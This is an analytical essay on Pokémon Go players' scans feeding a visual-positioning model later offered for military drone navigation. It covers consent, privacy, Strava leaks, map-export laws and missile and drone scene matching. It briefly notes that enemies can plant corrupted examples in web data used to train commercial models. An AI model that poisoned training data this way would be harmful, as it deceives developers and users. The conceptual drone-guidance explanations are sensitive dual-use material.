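Commercial models absorb personal data from websites and data brokers, which the researchers see as a link between people's ordinary online lives and automated target lists. Since nobody can reliably remove such data from a model or stop it leaking, they want developers to keep it out of the training set. They also want armies to trace the data and labour behind any AI system they use, and to examine whether they could build models without commercial sources. Building models separately would also protect the armies, because an enemy can plant corrupted examples in the web data that commercial models learn from. The researchers also want limits on transferring personal data to cover models trained on it. A 2024 American order restricted sales of bulk personal data to "countries of concern" but did not cover such models.

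The same argument applies to police. Government agencies can buy from brokers data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and a model trained on that data automates this workaround. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest limits on passing personal data to third parties for intelligence purposes. Nissenbaum likewise distinguishes a fellow protester who notices somebody at a rally from a police camera that records them. But she also treats a warrant as a legitimate condition for a flow of information, so her theory supports strict conditions on police access more readily than a complete ban.

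The evidence for these steps is uneven. The systems used in Gaza show what AI-assisted targeting can do, but the researchers acknowledge that they are not foundation models. The military examples that do involve foundation models were mostly proposals and sales pitches in 2024, such as the suggestion that pictures from the image generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. The researchers also overstate the case against secrecy. One of the attacks they cite recovered only part of a commercial language model, far less than a working copy.

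Their point about data is stronger, and it applies especially to positioning systems. Niantic Spatial's precise mode works only where somebody has already scanned, so whoever controls the scans has some control over where the system works, unless an army can get equivalent images elsewhere. Positioning can also be used directly for target acquisition. A drone that knows its own position and orientation, and the distance to a vehicle in its image, can calculate the vehicle's coordinates with the same geometry that places a window corner on a map.

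### The fountain problem

Khlaaf and colleagues treat any information that can "distinguish or trace" somebody's identity as personal. A video of a fountain with the faces blurred hardly qualifies. The raw upload reveals more because it includes the phone's position, and so the player's, and a series of uploads would show a person's movements to anyone who could link them. A scan of De Hingh's flat is personal by any standard. But if developers removed only personal data in this sense, they would delete the scan of the flat and keep the fountain videos, and the resulting model would guide a robot through a town about as well as before.

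The researchers also propose a broader restriction that would cover the fountain scans. It would apply to data for AI that supports particular military functions, including reconnaissance and "access and maneuver". Positioning data fits that description, but so do satellite images and most street maps, so the rule would burden many civilian users.

Records that are harmless individually can also be revealing in bulk. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney reminded Taylor that data from the fitness app Strava had exposed the location of military facilities, though a single jogger's route looks harmless. Nissenbaum sees such raw data as a problem for her own theory, because bare GPS coordinates have no obvious meaning and people have no norms about them until somebody combines them into something that matters.

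The better reply is that the consent argument does not depend on personal data. A translator can object if a client uses her work in war propaganda, even if the text reveals nothing about her. Players also supplied work, and they can object to its use whether or not it reveals who they are. This reply preserves the objection but changes it from a complaint about privacy to one about labour, and data-protection law may then give the players little help.

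### One scan among millions

Van den Hoven's description of what the players did, "perhaps minimally but still effectively", is easier to defend for the players as a group than for any one player. A ten-second scan of 300 images is one part in 100 million of a 30-billion-image collection, and the model would have worked just as well without any one player's scans.

Blame also requires knowledge, and van den Hoven himself told Trouw that the players "have clearly been fooled", as NL Times reported, so on his account they were wronged. De Hingh, who called the news "tragic", was distressed at having been drawn in, which is reasonable even for someone who did nothing wrong. Players who keep scanning after reading the reports are in a different position, although each scan still adds next to nothing.

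Responsibility therefore has to sit with organisations, and there it tends to scatter. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, describe "organized irresponsibility", in which everyone along a chain can deny having control. They illustrate it with a formula:

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

Here n is the number of actors in the chain, α is the chance that each further actor cooperates, and ρ is the share of responsibility that anyone can still enforce. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 13%. These values are assumptions, so the result only illustrates the idea. The pattern does fit the Pokémon Go case. The players did not know, Niantic Spatial says it shares no scans, and Vantor says it uses no game data.

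Sahoo and colleagues, who write mainly about universities and research funders, propose a binding veto over the transfer or deployment of a technology. Conditions set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military integration, would activate the veto, and communities exposed to the technology would share the decision. They concede that hostile interests might capture the body that holds the veto. The military condition makes no exception for a country defending itself against invasion.

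### Which army benefits

The objectors disagree about whether it matters which army uses the scans. Kesteloo's argument applies to every army, because the players never agreed to help any of them. De Hingh's feelings depend partly on the war, and he told Trouw that he was "very opposed" to President Trump's war against Iran. Van den Hoven told the newspaper that it is a good development if visual positioning helps Ukraine win a just war. But he fears that the system will fall into the wrong hands, and he wants Europe to build an equivalent so that it does not depend on foreign navigation.

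Khlaaf and colleagues write largely about what adversaries of the United States could do with commercial models, but their main example of harm comes from an American ally, and they address their call for restrictions to states and militaries worldwide. Choosing a deserving customer does not remove their concern, since the buyer's enemies may obtain the same ability. Defenders of military use can reply that some enemies already have it. DroneXL reports that a downed Russian drone had been matching its camera's view to stored pictures of the terrain, which withholding player scans from Ukraine would not have prevented.

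An obvious remedy for the consent objection is to ask players for permission. Some might let Ukraine use their scans but refuse the United States, or the reverse. But Niantic promised in 2020 not to tie the videos to player accounts. If it kept that promise, its successor may be unable to tell whose permission it needs, or which scans to delete when a player refuses.

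## The case for general use and open release

Niantic Spatial responds to the consent objection that players opted in, as Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026) reported. Players scanned places deliberately, whereas most people whose photographs end up in AI training sets were never given a choice. The licence players accepted, as quoted by PocketGamer.biz, also let Niantic "create derivative works" from their content, and the company could argue that a trained model is such a work.

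Defenders can answer the complaint that players did not know about military uses by arguing that people who contribute to something shared rarely control its uses. Programmers who publish open-source software accept that armies may run it, but they know this in advance, as do the volunteers who have been building OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, since 2004. Its licence lets anyone use the data for any purpose, provided that they credit the project and share improvements to the database. Niantic told its players in 2020 that their videos would improve a game, so the comparison supports OpenStreetMap better than it supports Niantic.

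If the only problem was what Niantic told players, a company could avoid it by naming its defence customers on the upload screen, and the technology itself would need no further justification. Van den Hoven takes roughly this view, since he thinks the players were fooled and still wants a European version of the system. He told Trouw that if Elon Musk turned off his Starlink satellites, "everyone loses their way", as NL Times reported. Starlink mainly provides internet access, so the example is imprecise. Europe has its own navigation satellites, Galileo, but a jammer can block their signals as easily as those of GPS.

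### Navigation when satellite signals fail

Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, reports thousands of such events every day. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) estimates that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. In early 2026, during the war with Iran, ships in the Middle East faced the highest concentration of jamming on record, according to Global Issues' *Battle to control GPS and radio signals raises civilian safety concerns* (2026). Aid workers, peacekeepers and emergency services also lose navigation.

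Law offers limited protection against the jamming of satellite navigation. The UN agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping expressed "grave concern" in a joint statement (ITU, 2025), and in the text on the IMO website they ask governments to protect civilian and humanitarian operations from interference. But the International Telecommunication Union's rules on radio frequencies exclude military uses, and armies do much of the jamming. Anyone who must keep moving near a war needs another way to find their position, which is the best argument for selling visual positioning widely.

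The argument applies to some victims of jamming much better than others. A ship in the Strait of Hormuz has no streets around it to compare with a map, and an airliner above the clouds cannot see the ground. Street-level maps can help an aid convoy in an unfamiliar town or a robot that has to find a particular door. They are also useful to people unaffected by jamming. Niantic Spatial lists Snap as a partner on a map for augmented-reality glasses, and the games company Ubisoft and the studio Sugar Creative as partners on virtual objects fixed to real places. Glasses that draw an arrow on a doorway need a position accurate to centimetres and an exact viewing direction, which an ordinary satellite receiver cannot supply even with a perfect signal.

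Hayden also argues for a single shared map. Today each robot or drone generally builds its own. With a shared map, a robot entering a building could start from what earlier machines recorded there and add its own images. Each new customer would improve the service for the others, so separating civilian from military users would give both a poorer map. Niantic Spatial has not yet built such a map at scale.

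Sharing on that scale would also tie civilians more closely to armies. A food-delivery robot could update the map that a soldier uses the next day. Hayden lists command and control of defence operations among the uses, along with "immersive rehearsals", in which people practise in a 3D copy of a place before going there. Firefighters or police could rehearse a rescue or a raid on a flat that way. Hayden's colleague Tory Smith has suggested he would like to collect more indoor imagery, according to NL Times.

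Ukrainians can help their army more directly by reporting enemy movements through a phone app called e-Enemy. An analysis in Opinio Juris (2025), an international-law blog, raises the possibility that states break the law of war by encouraging such reports, because civilians who take part in military efforts expose themselves to harm. It relies on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to keep them, where feasible, away from military targets. In exceptional cases, a report through the app might count as direct participation in hostilities, which would remove the civilian's protection from attack for as long as the participation lasts.

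A player who filmed a statue for game items comes nowhere near that threshold. The usual test requires a direct causal link to the harm and an act designed to help one side against another, and a scan made years earlier for a game meets neither condition. A delivery firm whose robots sent live pictures to an army during a battle would face much greater legal risk, and its servers could become a lawful target if they made an effective contribution to the fighting. A company could reduce this risk by giving the army a separate copy of the map and keeping new civilian images out of it, but it would lose some of the benefit of sharing.

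### Whether accuracy saves lives

On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones flew 40 kilometres into Latvia and struck an empty fuel depot in the town of Rēzekne. Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister lost his job. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On one night in November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and a warning to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

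A drone that compares its camera's view with a stored map can notice that it is in the wrong country even when its satellite signal is false. This is the simplest form of the claim that better positioning protects civilians. The Baltic cases support it only indirectly. Sybiha had an interest in blaming Russia for damage that Ukrainian drones caused, and neither report discusses whether visual positioning would have kept the drones on course. Many of these flights also take place at night, when matching camera images is harder. Ukrainian companies are also developing their own navigation systems, so the stray drones don't show that Ukraine needs one from Niantic Spatial.

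Accuracy also matters when a weapon reaches the right town. Military engineers measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of all shots land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the share that lands farther away than a distance r is:

share = 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

Suppose a block of flats stands 20 metres from an ammunition store. With a CEP of 20 metres, half of all shots aimed at the store land at least 20 metres from it, though many of those fall in other directions. With a CEP of 10 metres the share is about 6%, and with 5 metres it is one in 65,000. These figures exclude the blast, which can reach the flats even after a perfect hit, and gross failures such as a spoofed drone.

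The law of war gives this arithmetic some moral weight. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Better positioning makes more precautions feasible, so a commander who has an accurate system needs a good reason to use an inaccurate one beside a block of flats. The military ethicist Lonneke Peperkamp, in *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* (2024), accepts that digital technology brings real military advantages, including guided weapons that can limit harm to bystanders, but warns that it also raises problems. Van den Hoven allows that a country fighting an invasion may have a just cause for which to use such weapons.

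Advocates tend to overlook the limits of this duty. Most military lawyers do not read it as requiring a state to buy the most precise weapon on the market, and it does not settle whether a company may use a game's scans to build one. Article 57 also requires attackers to verify that the target is military. The Israeli systems that Khlaaf and colleagues describe made errors in choosing whom to attack, and more precise guidance does not prevent a strike on someone wrongly listed as a target.

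Another objection is the rebound effect, in which more accurate strikes lead armies to strike more often, much as efficient cars may encourage people to drive more. If better positioning cut the average from 0.5 civilian deaths per strike to 0.2, total deaths would exceed their old level once an army launched more than two and a half times as many strikes. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) cites a related argument by Sterbenz and Trager that autonomous weapons, by reducing the need for soldiers on the ground, make force easier to use and may make escalation more likely, even though fewer people die at first.

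The law itself could contribute to a rebound, in which more accurate weapons lead to more attacks. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A more accurate weapon lowers the expected harm, so some strikes that were unlawful with the old weapon become lawful with the new one. Even an army that followed the rule scrupulously could attack more targets in towns than before.

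Defenders of precision reasonably reply that, in some cases, better guidance can reduce the number of strikes as well as the harm from each. An army that expects most of its drones to miss sends several at one target, but might send one if they were more accurate. Whether the number of strikes falls probably depends on what limits the army. An army short of drones can use the added accuracy to reach more targets with the same stock, while one with more drones than worthwhile targets will mostly waste fewer. To settle the question for visual positioning, researchers would need figures on strikes and civilian casualties from before and after an army adopted it, and neither Niantic Spatial nor Vantor has offered any.

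Jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its pilot as well as its satellite signal. Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at UNIDIR, told UN News that this is one of the key justifications for adding AI to weapons, because a drone without a link must rely on AI "to navigate, select and sometimes engage targets". Visual positioning provides only the navigation, so a government could permit it and still require a person to choose every target before launch. That is workable for a fixed target such as a fuel depot, but vehicles and soldiers move, and an army that has lost contact with its drones will be tempted to let the drones select targets. Jamming also protects towns from incoming drones, so a positioning system that works despite jamming can expose civilians on one side while sparing those on the other.

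### Open maps and open models

The case for open release draws on a longer record, including the response to the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. Hundreds of volunteers around the world traced streets and damaged buildings from satellite images into OpenStreetMap, and rescue teams in Port-au-Prince used the map. No company had a commercial reason to map the city so quickly and in such detail.

Open models extend this from maps to software that analyses images. In 2023 NASA and IBM released Prithvi, a geospatial foundation model trained on free American and European satellite images, under a licence that permits any use. Researchers can adapt it to outline floods, burned land or crops. IBM said at the launch that Prithvi improved on earlier methods by 15% with half as much labelled data. Labelling is expensive because somebody has to mark the flooded area by hand in every example, so the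 saving matters most to a poor country's disaster agency or a small research group.

A model like Prithvi has limited military use because the images behind it show 30 metres of ground per pixel, and a tank fills only about 3% of a pixel. Vantor sells images at about 30 centimetres per pixel, which cover the same area with about 10,000 pixels. A well-funded army can already buy those images, along with the terrain data that Vantor uses to position drones, so withholding the open model would mainly hurt people who cannot afford them.

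Sorting the data into civilian and military kinds would not help much either. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues that outsiders can hardly tell the two apart at the level of data or algorithms, because the same inputs serve both. He considers computing power a more promising place to look. His remedies include limits on specific weapons, for which his case study is the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Khlaaf and colleagues would rather control the data, but they are concerned with personal information, while Hickey asks how one state can judge another's intentions. An image of farmland at 30 metres per pixel contains almost nothing personal, so their proposal would barely affect Prithvi.

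The savings that help a disaster agency also help a weak army or a police force with no image analysts. An open model adds the most to what these users could otherwise get. A government that wants to evict a minority could adapt one to find new settlements across a whole province. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a licence that forbids such use won't stop a user who ignores it.

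Open release also helps people who monitor governments from outside. Human rights groups have used satellite images to document burned villages in Darfur and Myanmar, where the governments kept investigators out. Hickey thinks foundation models could also help outsiders distinguish military activity from civilian. A repressive government has police on the ground and its own land records, so it often needs a free model less than the people watching it from abroad do. It is therefore reasonable to expect open release to help those people more than the government when the satellite images are too coarse for anyone to recognise a person or a house.

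The case for open release is much weaker for street-level imagery, which can show where somebody lives. Niantic Spatial cannot cite the record of open data in its favor anyway, because it gave academics only a small share of its scans and sells access to the system built on the rest. A rescue team or a small town's mapping volunteers can use that system only on the company's terms.

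## The case for guarding geographic data as a security asset

The dispute over the Pokémon Go scans is mostly about what players agreed to. Some governments, however, argue that a rival must not collect a detailed record of a country's streets and buildings, or of the people moving through them, regardless of who consented. One person's upload can expose others. For example, a soldier who posts his morning run may also reveal where his unit sleeps.

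### Bases that joggers drew

In late 2017 Strava, a fitness app for recording and sharing runs, published a world map of its users' activity, with the most heavily used paths shown brightest. *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the map drew on more than three trillion data points and includes the account of Nathan Ruser, the student who noticed that it revealed military bases. Europe and the United States were bright almost everywhere, but SBS reported that most of the Middle East was dark, and there the routes of soldiers jogging around a base showed its outline.

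Strava's map named nobody, but combining thousands of routes hides individual joggers only in places like London, where many people use the app. It can't hide soldiers who are the only users for miles around. On 27 January 2018 Ruser wrote on Twitter that American bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable", and journalists began checking sites in Iraq and Somalia, as Fortune (2018) reported. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, credits the map with revealing an unknown American base in Niger. The routes probably mattered more than the bases, because armed groups already knew where some bases were but could use supply routes to decide where to plant bombs.

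The Pentagon banned location features for deployed staff later that year, but soldiers kept posting their runs. In August 2026 Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East. Iran later attacked many of those sites. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, 76% of the recorded runs began or ended at the same barracks, according to 红星新闻's *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation. Iranian missiles struck the base's housing in July and killed three soldiers. In Bahrain, a Navy contractor left a base after an attack, and Iran struck his hotel a few days later.

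The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that Iran used the app. Iran has not confirmed that it did, and L'Orient Today reports that an American official denied that location tracking played a major role in the attacks. Iran also had other sources. Its Revolutionary Guards said that people in Jordan and Kuwait had been sending them the positions of American forces through a social media account, and L'Orient Today describes a report alleging that Iran tracked phones through the region's telecoms networks. The runs could also show which buildings on a base were occupied, which a satellite image doesn't show.

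According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a Strava user calling himself "Kevin D" posted 60 fake runs at 30 Israeli bases in four days in October 2024. Strava shows its users who else has exercised on the same route, so each fake run could reveal the profiles of soldiers who had exercised there. In March 2026 a French sailor posted a seven-kilometre run from the deck of the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, and the newspaper Le Monde used it to find the ship in satellite images. Task & Purpose points out that France had announced the deployment and that carriers are not hard to track, but the run still showed which area of sea to search that day.

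Nearly 520 people at British bases had shared their routes on fitness apps, including 110 at Faslane, the home of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, according to Thomas Layton of the radio station LBC. Reporters had traced one person to a particular submarine. The Ministry of Defence replied that fitness apps are not an operational threat and that the locations of bases are already public, Sky News reported. The point about locations is fair, but it doesn't address the risk of linking individuals to submarines.

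People who never post a run can be exposed too, because many ordinary apps sell their users' movements to data brokers. In April 2026 Central Command told Senator Ron Wyden, without giving details, that it had received several reports of adversaries using such data to target or watch American personnel (Satter, 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*). As early as 2016, an American defence contractor used commercial data to follow special operations forces from their home bases to a staging post in Syria. By the spring of 2026, according to Lawfare, Chinese companies, some with ties to China's army, were advertising intelligence on American movements in the Middle East.

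### Early suspicion of Pokémon Go

Officials worried about Pokémon Go well before it collected any scans. In the summer of 2016 Israel's army told soldiers not to play on its bases, and Indonesian police briefly held a French player who had wandered into a military compound. Canadian officers found that the game had placed PokéStops on their bases and sent staff out with phones to look for more. Most of these worries were about trespassers, or about phones using their cameras and satellite receivers in restricted places. But in January 2017 Chinese regulators said they would not yet license such games, and their reasons included the security of geographic information as well as the safety of players in traffic.

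The player scans that began in 2020 make that reason look less far-fetched than it did at the time. But scans mainly show what a place looks like, whereas Strava's records show where people are and when, and all the documented harm to soldiers involves records of people's movements. Suspicions have also gone beyond the evidence. In 2024 a Belarusian defence official claimed on television that the game was a tool of Western intelligence, offering as proof that many Pokémon had appeared at an air base.

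Images can still help an enemy. According to Slayton, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned in July 2026 that Iran was using photographs and videos from his troops' phones to assess its strikes and choose further targets. But those were recent pictures of places under attack, while most player scans show a mural or statue as it looked months or years earlier.

### China's licences to map

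China's Surveying and Mapping Law, revised in 2017, requires foreign companies to get official approval and a Chinese partner before surveying anything in the country. The law defines surveying broadly, to include measuring the shape and position of natural features and man-made structures as well as processing and supplying the results. In 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources applied this definition to cars that record their surroundings while logging their own position, so a foreign-owned carmaker must have a licensed Chinese firm collect such data. By the same reasoning, a foreign game that asked players in Shanghai to film statues would probably need a licence.

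Public maps must also use a national coordinate system that shifts every point by up to several hundred metres. A satellite fix plotted on such a map without correction can appear on the wrong street. Programmers worked out the formula years ago, and free software now converts coordinates in both directions.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, backs these rules with public warnings. In December 2023 it said that foreign geographic software was collecting sensitive data in China, including some related to the military. In October 2024 it accused a foreign company of illegal mapping under cover of research on self-driving cars. The ministry said the company had worked through a Chinese partner with a mapping licence. If so, the partner requirement did not prevent the collection it was meant to control. The ministry did not name the company, so outsiders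 cannot check the claim.

### South Korea and Google

South Korea restricts the export of the state's own maps. Google asked for detailed map data in 2007 and 2016, and the government refused both times because the data could expose military and security sites. The disputed data is at a scale of 1:5,000, so one centimetre represents 50 metres. A map that accurate, laid over satellite pictures, gives an attacker coordinates for whatever the pictures show. South Korea has particular reason for concern because it has never signed a peace treaty with the North.

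On 27 February 2026 the government gave conditional approval, and on 13 November it confirmed that Google had met the main security conditions. Google has removed latitude and longitude for South Korean territory from Google Maps and Google Earth. It must also delete Street View pictures in and around all military and security facilities, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026). Google must use satellite images that the country's mapping agency has already processed for security, and it may not alter them. It also built a control system that blocks app updates that could restore the coordinates, according to The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026).

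Google has reportedly chosen the Korean navigation company TMAP Mobility to process the map data on servers in South Korea. The government then reviews the processed data before it leaves the country, as 박 (2026) reports in *정부, 구글 지도 반출 조건 이행 확인…국외 이전 수순*. TMAP will supply only fixed information such as roads, buildings and addresses, not its users' journeys. Google may start using the data in 2027, and the government can suspend or cancel the permit after a serious breach.

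Removing the coordinates is the weakest of these conditions. Anyone who knows the true positions of two landmarks on a flat map can calculate the coordinates of everything else on it, because those positions give four numbers, enough to solve for the map's scale, its rotation, and its shift in each of two directions. A tourist with a phone can collect both positions in an afternoon. Deleting pictures of a base withholds information that is harder to replace, though the gap may show that there is something to hide.

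### The American rule on bulk data

The United States restricts deals that give certain kinds of data to a "country of concern" or a "covered person". The Justice Department's rule, 28 CFR Part 202, carries out an executive order of February 2024. The department published the rule in January 2025, and it took effect that April. It was still in force in August 2026, according to the official text in eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The original countries of concern were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Covered persons include companies at least half owned by one of those governments, companies based in those countries, and people who live there or work for such companies.

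For "precise geolocation data", meaning data that places a person or device within 1,000 metres, the threshold is more than 1,000 American devices within 12 months. The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data too. An American company may not sell or license such a dataset to a covered person. It may hire a covered person as a supplier or employee, or accept one as an investor, only if it meets set security requirements.

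The rule sets no minimum amount of data for sensitive government sites, so a location record from a single phone inside a listed area is enough to trigger it. A law firm's note on Mondaq counts 736 such sites. The rule is meant to hide what happens at these places, but its list shows where they are. The government doesn't explain what stands in the listed areas, and the firm used AI to identify them.

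The rule would probably not have stopped the Strava map, because it governs sales, supply contracts, jobs and investments, and Strava published its map free for the whole world. Soldiers who post their runs publicly aren't selling anything either. The rule fits the data broker trade much better, and it went further than industry wanted. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the draft's definitions of "access" and "covered data transaction" were together too broad.

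### Trained models and a Saudi owner

The final American rule partly closes the gap that Khlaaf and colleagues found in the 2024 order, which left out AI models. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the personal health data it was trained on. Licensing it to a covered person counts as a prohibited sale if the company knew, or should have known, that users could extract the data.

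The rule probably doesn't cover a neural map. Selling the raw scans of more than 1,000 American players to a Chinese company would very likely break the rule, because the scans contain the phones' positions. The trained map keeps a place's geometry but not the videos, so a foreign buyer who uses it probably gains no access to the protected data. The buyer can still navigate by the map, which is what would worry a defence ministry.

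The South Korean conditions cover coordinates, images, processing and security incidents, but published accounts of them do not mention model training. They also apply to official survey data, so a model built from players' videos of Seoul falls outside them. China's law comes closest to covering a model. Its definition of mapping includes processing and supplying the results, so both training a neural map of a Chinese street and offering it as a positioning service would plausibly count as mapping. But the law is hard to enforce against a company that trains its model abroad on videos tourists have already put online.

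Saudi ownership of Scopely, which bought Pokémon Go in 2025, triggers none of these rules. Saudi Arabia was not on the American list of countries of concern, and an American company may sell location data to a Saudi buyer if the contract forbids passing it on to a listed country. Chinese law and the South Korean conditions apply to all foreign companies, whether Saudi or American. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was best placed to object, because it can block a foreign purchase or impose conditions on it when the buyer would gain sensitive data about Americans. Its reviews are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it examined the sale. Scopely also invested $50 million in Niantic Spatial, the company that kept the scans.

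### Whom the rules protect

These rules protect military bases far more carefully than homes. The US rule protects even one phone's location inside a listed military site, but it lets a covered person buy data on the movements of 900 people in an ordinary suburb. A broker can also sell that data to American police or a private investigator without breaking the rule. South Korea orders Google to delete street pictures around its military facilities, but does not do the same for the street of a woman hiding from a violent former husband. China's law keeps foreign mapmakers out but does not limit what the Chinese state collects about its own citizens.

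Defenders could answer that protecting soldiers is a legitimate aim and that privacy law exists for everyone else. They could add that civilians also live near bases, and that the Bahrain strike hit a hotel. This answer is reasonable up to a point, but it means that a security rule should not count as privacy protection.

Protectionism is harder to separate from security, because the same condition can serve both. For two decades, Google competed with local rivals without the detailed map. Naver Map had 31.2 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, against 10.5 million for Google Maps. 변 (2026) reports in *구글, 이달 비공개 공간정보산업 상생포럼 추진…고정밀지도 반출 상생안 제출하나* that Google has been preparing a closed-door forum on support for the Korean mapping industry, reportedly to satisfy the government before the export goes ahead. Korean companies want firm investment plans from it. Helping local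 start-ups doesn't hide military sites, so at least part of the bargain is industrial policy. The security concern may still be valid, and the government did eventually grant the permit.

Secrecy about places can also hide what a government does to its own people. In 2020 journalists at BuzzFeed News found likely detention camps in Xinjiang by looking for spots that the Chinese company Baidu had blanked out on its satellite maps and checking them against foreign images. They could do this only because China did not control the satellites that took those images.

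Those who object on the players' behalf, those who favour general use and those who would guard the data as a security asset disagree about values and about four matters of fact. The first is how much consumer data adds to what an army can already get from satellites, drones and commercial suppliers. The second is who is exposed, as generals are concerned with barracks and privacy lawyers with private homes. The third is whether anyone can trace a video after a company has trained a model on it. Rules on consent and export both assume so, but defenders of open release doubt it. The fourth, on which every proposal to restrict data or models depends, is whether the limits hold when a determined government or a patient stalker tries to get around them.

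## How much consumer scans add to military navigation and targeting

Player scans are useful to an army only if they add something it can't get elsewhere, and how much they add depends on who uses them. A drone at 500 metres sees roofs and roads, while a soldier in an alley sees doors and walls. Weapons designers solved much of the drone's navigation problem almost fifty years ago.

### Scene matching before consumer data

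The American Tomahawk cruise missile flies by inertial guidance, estimating its position by adding up every acceleration and turn its sensors measure. Small errors accumulate, so the missile has to check its position on the way. It can use GPS, compare the height of the ground below with stored elevations, or compare photographs of the ground with stored images using the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC). Irani and Christ's *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994) ranks DSMAC as the most precise of these methods. Engineers designed it in the late 1970s, and American planners used it for strikes on Iraq in the Gulf War.

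Before a missile's flight, an analyst searches reconnaissance photographs for distinctive ground. Software lowers the resolution and turns each pixel black if it is darker than its surroundings or white if it is brighter. During the flight, a video camera photographs the ground, with a strobe light at night, and the missile's computer processes the frames in the same way. It compares each frame with every possible position on the stored map and counts the matching pixels.

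At a wrong position, about half the pixels agree by chance. If a frame had 2,500 independent pixels, chance scores would nearly always fall between 47% and 53%, and a position where 70% agreed would be unmistakable. But real pixels are not independent, and a housing estate with identical roofs can produce high scores in several wrong places. The later version of DSMAC deals with this by shifting the scores from each frame by the distance the missile has flown since the previous one, then adding them together. The high scores at the correct position line up and the false ones scatter, so the sum can reveal the right position even when no single frame does.

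The engineers chose the low resolution because computation grows with the fourth power of resolution, so halving the resolution cuts it to a sixteenth. Fine detail was also of little use, because the reconnaissance photographs were often months old, and shadows and foliage had changed.

Vantor's Raptor software does this job more flexibly, by matching a drone's ordinary video to a 3D terrain model. Vantor told PC Gamer, in *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems*, that its positioning is "underpinned by our own 3D data that we produce from our satellite imagery". The dates support this, since Vantor (2025), then called Maxar, launched Raptor in March 2025, nine months before it announced the partnership with Niantic Spatial. At launch, it gave the typical error in a drone's position as under 10 metres. It now gives under 7 metres and says that the software works at night and from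 as low as 120 metres. Its terrain data cover more than 100 million square kilometres, about two thirds of the Earth's land.

### Camera navigation in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use cheaper systems similar to DSMAC. In October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian one called Susanin, which it had found on the long-range attack drones Geran-4 and Geran-5. Technicians load pictures of the planned route before launch, and the drone's computer compares them with what its camera sees. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that ordinary terrain images from Google are good enough for basic orientation, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Anyone can view those images for free. He also said Russia had already used similar technology on three smaller drones,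 Molniya, V2U and Lancet.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, draws partly on Russian Telegram channels to describe how Susanin works with the drone's other sensors. A satellite signal, if available, narrows the area the software has to search for a match. The camera corrects the position at planned checkpoints, and the drone flies by inertial guidance between them. If the software finds no match at one checkpoint, the drone continues to the next. The system looks for straight lines and sharp contrasts over cities, and follows roads, power lines and riverbeds over plains. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres, but they have good reason to exaggerate.

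Susanin works badly in fog, heavy rain and darkness, and hardly at all over water, snowfields or open steppe. Floods and new buildings can make its reference pictures useless. But *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian presidential adviser warned Ukraine may have to switch off road lighting if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night.

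Ukraine's defence ministry has described drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to the target area, then onboard software takes over and compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before the flight (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). Several companies sell this ability as an add-on. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes compact chips with built-in software, and sometimes a camera, that fit many kinds of drone. OSCAR, from the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, matches the camera's view to mapped landmarks, according to NextGenDefense.

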